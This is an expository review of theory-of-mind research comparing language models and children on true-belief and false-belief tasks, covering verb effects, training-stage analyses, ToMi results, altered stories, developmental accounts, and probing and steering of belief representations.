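The 192 passages written for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* can be used to measure the effect of a single verb. In one of the 12 scenarios, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Each scenario has 16 versions, which combine four choices with two options each: whether Sean watches the move or is out of the room, which place the passage mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final, unfinished sentence is "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".

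The correct answer is the same for both endings, but the version of GPT-3 that the researchers tested leaned towards the box, where the book started, after "thinks" and towards the basket after "goes to get".

In the 2026 study of 41 open-weight models, Trott and colleagues found this lean in the models on average and also in people. For people, "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the original place by about 2.8, near the middle of the range for the models. But what Sean had seen affected people's answers more than any model's. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5% accuracy, about the same as GPT-3 had earlier, while people reached 82.7%. Fourteen models in this sample were sensitive to whether the character saw the move. So were all seven additional models, most of them larger, but none of the seven scored above 73.4%.

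The researchers recruited 1,156 participants online, gave each of them one passage and based the human score on 613 of them. They excluded most of the others for wrongly answering at least one of two check questions, which asked where the object had been at the start and at the end. Without this filter, people who named one of the two places were right 73.1% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3. Many of those excluded were probably not paying attention, since three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place. GPT-3 answered both check questions correctly for 86% of the items.

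"Thinks" pushes answers towards the original place whether or not Sean saw the move, so it raises accuracy on false beliefs and lowers it on true beliefs. For example, if readers name the original place after "goes to get" 60% of the time when Sean missed the move and 20% of the time when he saw it, multiplying the odds of that answer by 2.8 raises these figures to 81% and 41%. Accuracy on false beliefs then rises from 60% to 81%, and accuracy on true beliefs falls from 80% to 59%. The true-minus-false gap goes from +20 to −22 points, while the average of the two accuracies stays at 70%.

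### Larger models and the reversal

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models from six families on the same passages and analysed the true-belief and false-belief conditions separately. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The word "thinks" had the same effect.

The table shows results for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of their main training on text. All scores are percentages. The last column lists the lowest and highest joint scores possible given the two accuracies.

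| Parameters | Final sentence | True belief | False belief | Gap | Possible joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | "goes to get" | 77 | 25 | +52 | 2–25 |
| 1 billion | "thinks" | 75 | 29 | +46 | 4–29 |
| 7 billion | "goes to get" | 100 | 4 | +96 | 4 |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 69 | 56 | +13 | 25–56 |
| 13 billion | "goes to get" | 90 | 54 | +35 | 44–54 |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 19 | 94 | −75 | 13–19 |
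| 32 billion | "goes to get" | 75 | 83 | −8 | 58–75 |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 35 | 98 | −63 | 33–35 |

(One sentence in the paper describes "thinks" as harming false-belief performance, but the scores show the opposite.)

After "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model gave the reality answer to both versions of 96% of the stories, much as a 3-year-old would. After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gave the original-state answer to both versions of at least 75% of the stories. In both cases, the model's answers depended little on what the character saw.

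With the action verb, the largest model got both versions right in at least 58% of stories, compared with 4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The improvement from size outweighs the fall in true-belief scores from 100% to 75%. With "thinks", however, the largest model got both versions right in only about a third of stories, not far above the 25% expected from random guessing.

The two 2026 studies report different results for individual models. Averaged over the four conditions, the 13-billion-parameter model scores 64% in this table. In the other study, its base version tied for the best score, which was about 10 points higher. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers calculated a word's probability. Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected for the chance that the model was starting a longer word, as when "book" becomes "bookshelf".

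Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that adults also seem to find the true-belief passages slightly harder than the false-belief ones, though the difference is much smaller than in the larger models. OLMo 2's errors therefore resemble children's at 1 billion parameters and adults' at 32 billion, but with a larger gap between the two kinds of passage than adults show.

### When the pattern appears in training

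The developers of OLMo 2 publish its training data and many saved copies of the model from different points in training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 of these copies for each model size, spread evenly over the main training stage. They counted an answer as correct only if the model was right with both final sentences.

True-belief and false-belief scores diverged during this stage, before the models were trained to follow instructions. Smaller models came to do better on true beliefs, and larger models on false beliefs. The 7-billion-parameter model had learned grammar well before this change. It passed 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens of text but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the passages. Its grammar score then remained stable, while its scores on the passages kept fluctuating.

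Later training changed the pattern but did not remove it. Across the 17 models, instruction training raised the low scores on false beliefs after an action verb, which reduced the contrast between the two verbs. Training for reasoning lowered those scores and also lowered true-belief scores. The reasoning result is based on fewer models, because only the OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families in the sample have versions trained to write out long reasoning. The method also measures the probability of the next word, so these models could not reason before answering.

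Kouwenhoven and colleagues could examine each stage of OLMo 2's later training separately. Training on example answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, helped the smaller models with false beliefs but did little for true beliefs. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it markedly lowered performance on true beliefs. They suggest that a model this large may learn the general form of a false-belief story and apply it even when the details don't fit.

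The model can't have memorised the passages, because the researchers searched its published training data and found only links to archive pages whose captured text did not include them. But the data almost certainly include many versions of the Sally and Anne story. Finding out how much these versions contribute would require training a model on text with them removed, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose.

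### Adding and subtracting "think"

If "thinks" causes the shift, then changing how the model represents that part of the sentence should change its answers too. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter instruct version of OLMo 2 with a method called steering, which alters a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text:

1. They took pairs of passages that differ only in the final sentence and recorded the activations at the last word of each.
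2. They subtracted the activations for "goes to get" from those for "thinks". The result is a list of numbers, v, that captures how the two differ.
3. While the model read a new passage, they added v to its activations or subtracted it.

In symbols, with λ set to 1 to add the difference and −1 to subtract it:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

To keep information about a scenario from leaking into its own test, they calculated v from the other 11 scenarios each time.

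Steering worked best at layers 10 to 12. Adding v to passages with "goes to get" raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, as if the sentence had contained "thinks". Subtracting v from passages with "thinks" did the reverse. However, adding v to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" made the model worse. It already scored near the maximum on those passages, and the researchers suspect that the redundant addition disrupted it.

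The researchers changed the model's activations and left the text alone, so the experiment shows more than a correlation between wording and answers. It is less clear that v stands for "think" in particular, because the two final sentences also differ in grammar and in what they describe, one a belief and the other an errand, and v includes all of these differences. Repeating the experiment with "Sean says the book is in the" would help separate them.

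### Why "think" suggests a mistake

Both research teams attribute the effect to how people use the verb "think". It is non-factive, so a speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went", not "Alex thinks that Bo went". Using "thinks" therefore hints that Bo may not have gone. Linguists call such a hint an anti-presupposition.

Writers follow the same habit, so in a large body of text "thinks" will often come before something doubtful or false. A model that learns to predict text can pick up this association. If it does, then in a story where the book is in the basket, the word "thinks" in "Sean thinks the book is in the" makes the model less likely to continue with "basket" and more likely to continue with "box".

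Trott and colleagues argue that this explains why people and models respond about equally to the verb but differ in how much they respond to what the character saw. The verb's association belongs to a word, and these models learn from patterns of words. To use what Sean saw, a reader has to picture the situation and keep track of who was where, which may be harder to learn from text alone. The conclusion holds only for the models they tested, which did not include the strongest proprietary ones.

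The studies leave a second explanation open. "Sean goes to get the book from the basket" suggests that the book is in the basket, since people usually get things from where they are. Some of the difference between the verbs may therefore arise because "goes to get" makes models more likely to name the book's real location, rather than because "thinks" makes them less likely to. The experiments used only these two kinds of ending, so they can't separate the two effects. It would help to add a passage in which Sean watches the move and the last sentence begins "Sean knows the book is in the". If the non-factive verb "thinks" is responsible, models should name the new place more often after "knows" than after "thinks".

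Young children don't seem to show this effect. In Wellman and colleagues' meta-analysis, the choice between "think" and "look" made no difference, perhaps because 3-year-olds don't yet reliably tell "think" from "know".

### The reversal on reworded ToMi stories

Reasoning models show a larger reversal on ToMi, a 2019 set of moved-object stories that a program generated from a few sentence patterns. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reworded the patterns with GPT-3 and filtered the results by hand. The scores researchers quote come from Kim and colleagues, who used 600 questions from this version.

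| Model | True belief | False belief | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.0 | 27.5 | +62.5 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 38.5 | +42.0 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 58.0 | 76.0 | −18.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5 | 77.0 | −17.5 | 68.3 |
| o1, high effort | 49.0 | 97.0 | −48.0 | 73.0 |
| o1, low effort | 37.0 | 98.5 | −61.5 | 67.8 |
| o1-preview | 36.0 | 100.0 | −64.0 | 68.0 |
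| o3-mini, high effort | 28.5 | 99.5 | −71.0 | 64.0 |

GPT-4o usually gave the reality answer, while o1-preview got every false-belief question right and nearly two-thirds of the true-belief ones wrong. Yet their averages differ by less than 9 points. Every model got the same questions, so wording alone can't explain why GPT-4o has a gap of +42 and o1-preview has a gap of −64. Reasoning doesn't always lead to a reversal, since QwQ, a reasoning model, has the largest positive gap in the table.

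#### Are the items flawed?

Automatic rewording could easily make it unclear whether a character was still in the room when the object moved. Kim and colleagues report a check of the BigToM items but no similar check of the ToMi items. They also don't report separate results for ToMi's questions about what one character thinks another believes.

If a true-belief story is badly written and the character has no way of knowing about the move, a model loses points for answering correctly. Such stories are very unlikely to account for all of the 64% of true-belief stories that o1-preview missed, because Qwen 2.5 72B scored 85.5% on true beliefs, and 63% on false ones, when it used a method called thought-tracing. Kim and colleagues developed this method, in which a model goes through a story step by step, notes what a character perceives, proposes four guesses about what the character believes,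 and gives more weight to guesses that fit the character's actions.

Qwen thus failed to give the original-state answer to 37% of the false-belief stories. If 64% of the supposed true-belief stories were really false-belief stories of ordinary difficulty, it should have given the listed answer to about 37% of those as well. Even with every other story right, its score would then be at most:

36% + 0.37 × 64% = 60%

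It scored 85.5%. By the same calculation, at most about 23% of the true-belief stories could be mislabelled in this way. Flawed items could explain a good part of an ordinary model's errors, but only about a third of o1-preview's.

#### A learned pattern or a failure to work out what the character saw

Every model answered nearly all of ToMi's factual questions correctly, so the models could track where the objects were. Their errors must come later, in inferring what the character saw or what follows from it.

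Thought-tracing raised both true-belief and false-belief scores for Qwen and Llama 3.3 70B, which a change of default alone could not do. When Kim and colleagues removed the step in which the model notes what the character perceived, average accuracy dropped by 13 to 20 points in the three models they tested. Removing the weighting of guesses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. These results give some evidence that models tend not to track what a character perceived unless something makes them do so.

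A model that skips this question must base its answer on something else. If it was trained on many stories like Sally's, it could give their usual ending, in which the character looks in the old place. This would explain why o1-preview and o3-mini are almost perfect on false beliefs and so poor on true ones. The explanation combines a failure to track perception with a learned pattern that the model uses instead.

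However, the length of the models' reasoning suggests that they don't apply such a pattern quickly or confidently. All the reasoning models wrote more before wrong answers to belief questions than before right ones. DeepSeek-R1 went through an average of 9.7 separate lines of thought before a wrong answer and 6.2 before a right one. Gong and colleagues suggest that, on other tests, long reasoning about mental states often replaces a correct first answer with a wrong one. But a model may also write more because a story is unclear, and more reasoning effort lowered o3-mini's true-belief score but raised o1's from 37% to 49%.

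Kim and colleagues do not explain how reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning models for correct answers, might produce the trade-off. OpenAI has not released the training data for o1 and o3-mini, so outsiders can't check how many false-belief stories it contains.

### Stories altered to remove the false belief

The idea that models learn the pattern of the test goes back to early 2023. Kosinski had just reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as 9-year-olds. Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) with eight variations on two of Kosinski's stories.

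In the first story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Ullman gave GPT-3.5 two unfinished sentences for each altered story. One stated a belief ("She believes that the bag is full of" or "John thinks that the cat is in the"). The other described a feeling or an action ("She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating" or "John will look for the cat in the"). The table shows the percentage probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the answer that was right in the original story.

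| Change to the story | After "believes" or "thinks" | After the other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 | 36 |
| Sam cannot read | 98 | 78 |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97 | 81 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87 | 63 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94 | 90 |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97 | 74 |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97 | 94 |
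| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 | 54 |

GPT-3.5 nearly always still gave the old answer. Even when Mark had moved the cat himself, the model answered that he thinks it is in the basket. Ullman suggested that repeated exposure to stories like Sally's had trained the model to predict that people will look where the object isn't.

The table also fits the later findings about verbs. In all eight stories, GPT-3.5 was more likely to give the outdated answer after "believes" or "thinks" than after the other sentence. The comparison is rough because the sentences about Sam differ in more than the verb. However, the four stories about the cat contrast "thinks" with "will look for", much as the 192 passages do.

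Not every altered story gives the character a true belief. If Sam can't read, she has no reason to believe anything in particular about the bag. Some altered stories also keep phrases that suggest a false belief. The story with the transparent containers still ends with the statement that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away". An accidental second space between two sentences also changed the likelier answer to the second sentence about the transparent bag from "popcorn" to "chocolate".

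*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) examined why models fail these stories. Spelling out inferences that people make without being told significantly improved the models' scores. In the transparent-bag story, one such inference would be that anyone who looks at the bag can tell what it holds. Missing that inference may reflect a gap in knowledge about bags, so failing the story doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't reason about beliefs.

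#### What newer models do

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned the answers. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories based on the same changes and gave them to GPT-5 at high effort, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with reasoning on and off.

The models solved most of the tests. With reasoning on, Claude got full marks on all five kinds of change that don't depend on what a character sees when walking into a room. With reasoning off, it made more mistakes. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes the label himself. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes because the label "would override his memory", but corrected itself when asked why.

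Nearly every model failed on two kinds of change to the stories. In one new story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. Every model answered that he would look for it on the chest. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task". The other story has a transparent bag and an aquarium. GPT-5 got half the marks on it, and every other model got none.

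De Haan and colleagues don't think pattern matching is the main reason. They argue that people solve these two stories by picturing the room, while a language model has to reason through several steps instead. The results for the other stories support part of this. The models generally did well with a see-through shoe box, but that story spells out the inference by adding "so you can see what is inside", which the aquarium story leaves out.

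The two failed stories are also weaker tests than they seem. Both end by saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and neither says that he looks around. A reader could reasonably think the question asks where Adu expects the flower to be as he walks in, which would make the chest the right answer. In Ullman's version with the cat on the basket, John looks around the room, and GPT-3.5 still failed. Adding a sentence to the new stories saying that Adu looks around, and removing the one about what he doesn't know, would show whether newer models also fail when the character clearly sees where the object is.

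## Older children who pass false-belief tests and fail true-belief tests

At about 4, children begin to pass the false-belief test by saying that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the cupboard where he left it. Many of them then start to give the same answer on the true-belief version, in which Maxi has watched his mother move the chocolate. They do worse on this version than 3-year-olds, who just say where the chocolate is.

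Psychologists used true-belief stories mainly to check that children who fail false-belief tests can follow the plot, so they rarely gave the stories to older children and were slow to notice this pattern. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017), in *Children's difficulty with true belief tasks*, gave two stories of each kind to 171 people. The table compares their scores with the 50% expected from guessing.

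| Age | True-belief stories | False-belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Above chance | No better than chance |
| 3½ | At chance | At chance |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Below chance | Above chance |
| 8 | At chance | Above chance |
| 10 | Above chance | Above chance |
| Adults | All correct | All correct |

The reversal may not show up in a group average. In a smaller experiment, 23 children aged about 3½ to 5½ averaged close to 50% in both conditions. But most of them gave the same kind of answer each time, either the reality answer or the original-state answer, so those who did well in one condition tended to do badly in the other.

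### A rule about seeing

William Fabricius and colleagues had predicted the dip. *True or False* (Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues, 2010) reported three studies of 188 children, which found the expected curve on two different true-belief tasks. Fabricius and colleagues think that children of 4 and 5 don't yet understand belief and instead use "perceptual access reasoning". *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* (Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, 2021) reduces this reasoning to two rules. The first is that people know what they can see, hear or touch and don't know what they can't. The second is that people who know act correctly and people who don't know act incorrectly.

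A child with these rules passes Maxi's false-belief test without considering what Maxi believes. The child reasons that Maxi can't see the chocolate when he comes back, so he doesn't know where it is and will go to the wrong cupboard. There are only two cupboards, so the wrong one is the one where Maxi left the chocolate.

The rules also produce errors about true beliefs, because on this account children think that a person knows something only while perceiving it. Neuroscience News' *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs* describes a version of the task in which Maxi puts a chocolate bar in a blue box and leaves, and his mother comes in but doesn't move the bar. Young children say that Maxi will look in the green box. They can't be naming the bar's original location, since Maxi put it in the blue box himself. They seem to expect him to look in the wrong place.

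Adding a third box should show whether children use the rules, because the rules exclude only the box with the chocolate and give no reason to prefer one empty box to the other. *Perceptual access reasoning* cites findings that 4- and 5-year-olds often choose the irrelevant box. But *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes a replication in which children did well with three options. The replication team suspected that the three yes-or-no questions in the earlier study had confused children.

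The 2021 monograph, which reports new data from 580 children aged 4 to 7, adds that children don't mention false beliefs when they justify correct answers. This is weak evidence that they lack the concept of false belief, because the children in Atance and O'Neill's study rarely used a false belief to explain an action, even when they had just reported that belief correctly.

### A question that seems to have a catch

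Hannes Rakoczy and Nese Oktay-Gür think the children understand belief but are puzzled by the question. Suppose three people are looking at a cat, and one asks another what the third thinks it is. The listener will wonder whether the cat is a robot or the third person has forgotten her glasses, because people usually ask what someone believes when there is some chance of a mistake. A 3-year-old takes the question literally and answers it correctly, but an older child who has begun to notice why people say things may conclude that the obvious answer is wrong.

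*Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) reports a clear example that arose during a warm-up for another test. The experimenter showed a child and a puppet an object, such as a bell, and asked what the puppet thought it was. Of 18 children, 14 refused to answer or said that the puppet thought it was something else, such as a nut. The puppet could see the bell, so a child following a rule about seeing would have answered correctly. After the experimenter explained that the task was easy, 17 of the 18 answered the next such question correctly.

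The table lists the changes that the two researchers made to true-belief tests in 2017 and 2020.

| Change to the test | Children | Result on true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| A second character misses the move | 101, aged 3, 4 and 6 | Above chance at every age |
| No question: the child uses a helper's hint to find a sticker | 75, aged 4 to 7 | Above chance at every age |
| The question is about a photo, not a belief | 31, aged 4 to 6 | Above chance |
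| Someone who missed the events asks the question, or a puppet known for silly questions | 126, aged 4 to 6, in three experiments | At or below chance |
| The same character is mistaken at another point in the story | 32, aged 4 and 5 | Below chance |
| The experimenter says that some questions are meant for much younger children | 32, aged 4 to 6 | Above chance only if true-belief stories came first |

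Two of the successes are weaker evidence than they seem. In the sticker game, the helper sees which of two identical boxes holds the sticker, and the boxes then change places while she is present or away. A child who always trusts her hint will find the sticker if she saw the swap and miss it if she didn't. The 4-year-olds scored above chance when she saw the swap and below chance when she didn't, so they may have simply trusted her hint. Only the 7-year-olds passed both versions, and Fabricius and colleagues also expect children to understand belief by that age.

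Children's success with photos doesn't show which account is right either, because a rule about what people see and know doesn't apply to a camera. The same is true of the sign questions in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks* (Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), where children again failed on true beliefs but had no trouble with a correct sign. These results do show that an obvious answer confuses children only when the question is about someone's mind.

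The failures count against parts of the pragmatic account. Children did no better when the questioner didn't know the answer and so had a good reason to ask, perhaps because the control questions had already revealed it. They also did no better when asked about a true belief just after the same character had been mistaken, although the possibility of error was then obvious.

### One character who saw and one who did not

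The most successful change was to add a second character. A horse and an ape watch someone put a ball in a box. The ape leaves. The horse sees the ball moved to another box, then leaves too. When both return, the experimenter asks where each thinks the ball is. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for these stories.

| Age | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
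| 3 | 73 | 40 | 28 |
| 4 | 71 | 75 | 69 |
| 6 | 84 | 89 | 83 |

Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy compare the last column with 25%, the score for guessing each answer separately. That standard is too low if the children assume that the two animals must disagree. A child who assumes this but doesn't know which animal is mistaken will get both answers right half the time. The three scores imply that the 4-year-olds gave the animals different boxes in 92% of the stories. They assigned the boxes correctly in about three-quarters of those, which is better than the 50% expected by chance, but by a smaller margin than 69% against 25%.

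The experimenter had also asked the children who was there when the ball moved, and corrected those who got it wrong. This may have helped by drawing their attention to what each animal saw, whether or not it made the later questions less odd.

### Testing both explanations at once

In Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's one-character stories, the character left, then came back before the object moved and watched it move. She missed nothing, so the seeing rules should have given the right answer, but children aged 4 to 6 still scored below chance. The result also counts against an account by Josef Perner and colleagues, in which 4-year-olds can't yet combine the two identities of an object, such as a pen that is also a rattle, within another person's belief. That account predicts errors only with such objects, but 4-year-olds did just as badly with ordinary ones.

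Fabricius and colleagues have since predicted that several details trigger the errors: the character leaves again after the move, nobody reminds the child that the character saw it, and the question is where the character will look *first*. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, varied these details together, and separately varied whether there was a second, mistaken character. They tested 165 children aged 4 to 7 with a story about a cat who sees a flower move. The table gives the results for the 117 who had first passed an ordinary false-belief test.

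| | Cat alone | With a cow who missed the move |
|---|---|---|
| Cat leaves after the move, no reminder, "look first" | 20% correct, below chance | Above chance |
| Cat stays after the move, reminder, "look" | Above chance | Above chance |

Across all four versions, children answered 72% of the true-belief questions correctly. If the groups were about equal in size, children must have averaged roughly 90% on the three easier versions.

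The lower left version resembles the 2017 stories, in which the character also watched the move after returning and the question didn't include "first". Children failed in 2017 and passed in 2025, and the most obvious difference is that the 2025 version reminded them that the cat had seen the flower move. So the reminder may matter more than the cat's absence. It could stop children from suspecting a trick. It could also remove doubt about whether the cat had noticed the move. Michael Huemer, Perner and colleagues raise a similar question in the title of a 2023 paper, "When are agents aware of what they have in view?" An experiment could separate these explanations by having the cat remark on the move herself, without the experimenter stressing it.

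The two main accounts disagree most clearly about the upper right version. The cat has left and returned and can't see the flower, so a child following the seeing rules should expect her to be as wrong as the cow. But children tended to answer correctly about both animals, which is good evidence against the claim that 4- and 5-year-olds think knowledge ends when perception does. A child could still succeed with a cruder idea than belief, that whoever saw the move will be right and whoever missed it will be wrong. With two boxes, a child who expects an animal to be wrong will again choose the old place.

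Fabricius replied in 2026 that in this version only the oldest children performed as the pragmatic account predicts, scoring 90%, while the 4½-year-olds scored 55%, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that these figures include children who had failed the false-belief test, and that every age group got at least 75% right among those who had passed it. The puzzle concerns children who pass, so this is the right group to examine, but it is small. The study spread 165 children evenly over four versions and four age groups, so only about ten 4-year-olds heard this version, and some of them had failed the false-belief test. Rakoczy and Schidelko acknowledge that this analysis was exploratory.

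On balance, the later tests favour the pragmatic account, because an explanation or a contrasting character can remove the errors without changing what the first character saw. They don't show that oddness is the only cause, and Rakoczy and Schidelko accept that children who understand belief may sometimes fall back on a simpler rule about seeing. No one has established why the errors disappear by about 10. In *How do children overcome their pragmatic performance problems*, Schidelko, Proft and Rakoczy (2022) propose that children get better at working out what speakers intend, perhaps helped by years of answering teachers' questions.

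### Whether the models' reversal has the same cause

Like these children, language models that do worse on true beliefs can usually say where the object is. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy's participants located it correctly 99% of the time, and the models tested on ToMi answered nearly all the factual questions correctly. Both can also do worse on true-belief questions after a false-belief story. Telling children that the questions were meant for younger children didn't help when false-belief stories came first, and a solved false-belief example lowered GPT-4's true-belief score on BigToM.

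The proposed causes are also similar, because a child could learn from conversation, and a model from text, to expect a mistake when someone's belief is mentioned. But a child also tries to work out why an adult is asking the question. The OLMo 2 models completed an unfinished sentence and nobody asked them a question, so the word "thinks" must have affected them more directly.

Wording also affects children differently from OLMo 2. The verb "thinks" lowered the model's true-belief scores, but children make errors whether they are asked where someone will look or what that person thinks. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür report that the two questions give largely the same results, so whatever makes children expect a mistake does not depend on the verb "thinks".

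Another difference appears when Maxi's chocolate is not moved. Children say he will look in a box that never held it, whereas the models of 2023 rarely went wrong on BigToM's backward control questions, where nothing relevant changes. Those models did struggle with true beliefs when the story stated the character's initial belief. They seem to favour the original state, while the children expect an error of any kind. The comparison is indirect, because the models with the largest reversals are newer.

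A better test would give the same stories to 5-year-olds and to the models that pass false-belief tests but fail true-belief tests. In one story, a cat puts a flower in a red box, leaves and returns, and the flower never moves. A responder who expects the cat to be mistaken will name another box, while one who favours the flower's original location will correctly answer "red". In another story, the cat watches the flower move from the red box to a blue one, and a third, green box is empty. A responder who expects the cat to be mistaken should sometimes answer "green", while one who favours the original location should answer only "red".

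Half of the children and half of the model runs would first receive a statement that some questions are very easy and have obvious answers. The statement contains no information about what the cat saw, so it shouldn't help a child or model that has failed to track her view. If it reduced true-belief errors in both groups without lowering their false-belief scores, and both had made the same kinds of errors beforehand, a shared cause would be much more likely. If it helped only the children, the models' reversal would look more like a habit learned from stories such as Sally's.

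## How a model stores a character's belief apart from the facts

When a model says that Noor believes the pitcher holds almond milk, even though she didn't see the milk being swapped, it may have failed to work out her belief, or it may have worked it out and answered from the facts anyway. Both failures produce the same answer, so researchers have examined the activations of open-weight models to see whether they contain the character's belief and whether it affects the answer.

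### Reading activations and changing them

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each of its layers adds to these numbers. Attention heads in the layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then predicts the next word from the information collected at the last token.

A probe is a small separate program that tries to read one piece of information from these numbers. It usually takes a weighted sum of the activations, x, and turns it into a probability:

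P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples with known answers, then test the probe on new examples. If it does well, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Zhu and colleagues made such examples from BigToM by adding a statement about the pitcher to the end of each story. Each statement has two labels, one for whether Noor believes it and one for whether it is true.

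| Did Noor see the swap? | Statement | Does Noor believe it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

The two labels match in only half of the rows, so a probe that detects only the facts will be right about Noor's belief 50% of the time. Adding what she saw to a weighted sum doesn't help, because seeing the swap makes "almond" right and "oat" wrong, so it doesn't make "yes" more or less likely overall. Berthiaume and colleagues' network needed a hidden unit for the same reason. If a probe reads Noor's belief accurately, this is therefore evidence that the model itself has combined the statement with what she saw, although it may have used a crude rule about the words "does not see".

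A probe with many parameters may mislead by fitting accidental patterns in its examples. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, using probes with as many as 16,385 parameters. To check for this problem, they shuffled the labels, and accuracy fell to chance. They also reduced the activations to a few main dimensions, and the probes kept most of their accuracy. The facts were generally readable from the first layers, but the character's belief only from the intermediate ones. Probes read beliefs more accurately in larger models and, especially among the smaller ones, in models trained further after the initial training on text. However, changing the prompt without changing its meaning could make the probes less accurate.

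The other problem is that a model may not use what a probe finds. To test this, researchers change some activations and see whether the answer changes as predicted. They can add a direction to the activations, as in the steering experiments with "thinks", or replace part of them with activations from another story. If the answer changes as predicted, the altered part can control it, but this doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that part, because unusual values may affect the answer by some other route. Researchers have better evidence if they remove the part during an ordinary run and the model can no longer answer correctly.

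### Steering Mistral-7B towards the character's belief

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues could read the facts from many of Mistral-7B-Instruct's attention heads, in all but the initial layers. They could read the character's belief from most heads no better than by guessing, but a small group in the middle layers gave more than 80% accuracy.

They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes in several directions. The table shows how each direction changed the percentage scores on backward questions, with the changes in percentage points in the last two columns.

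| Direction | TB | FB | Joint | Change in TB | Change in FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 91 | 22 | 16 | – | – |
| Random | 91 | 19 | 14 | 0 | −3 |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 90 | 22 | 15 | −1 | 0 |
| Away from "it is true" | 50 | 37 | 26 | −41 | +15 |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 61 | 44 | 41 | −30 | +22 |

Pushing the model towards the character's belief alone had almost no effect, possibly because a stronger signal about the facts outweighed it. The most successful direction represents only false beliefs, so adding it to every story amounts to assuming that the character is mistaken. As expected, this lowered the true-belief score, and the drop was larger than the gain in the false-belief score.

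The joint score shows that Mistral did more than change its default. It got both versions right more than twice as often, and the share of stories in which it got only the true-belief version right fell from 75% to 20%. But the share in which it failed both rose from 3% to 36%. Some of these failures may be unusable replies, which became more common when Zhu and colleagues steered the model on forward questions.

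Steering lowered the true-belief score less on those forward questions about belief, from 95% to 85%, while the false-belief score doubled from 33% to 66% and the joint score rose from 31% to 58%. For a second model, DeepSeek-7B, steering raised the false-belief score on the same questions from 47% to 74% but the joint score by only one point, so almost all of its apparent improvement was a change in its default answer.

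These experiments show that a model can represent a character's belief and still answer based on the facts instead. They don't explain how the model forms that representation.

### Looking back for what a character knows

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no way of knowing what is inside. If the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model works as follows:

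1. It marks the order in which things appear. Bob, the bottle and the beer each receive a mark for "first of its kind", and Carla, the cup and the coffee a mark for "second".
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of Bob's mark and the bottle's mark next to the beer's own. This ties the three together.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the last token. Attention heads match these with the copies stored at "beer" and fetch the beer's mark, which means "first drink".
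4. Later layers use that mark to find the word "beer" and fetch it as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these lookups a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a marker beside information it may need and another copy at the point where it will need that information. It then finds the information by matching the two copies.

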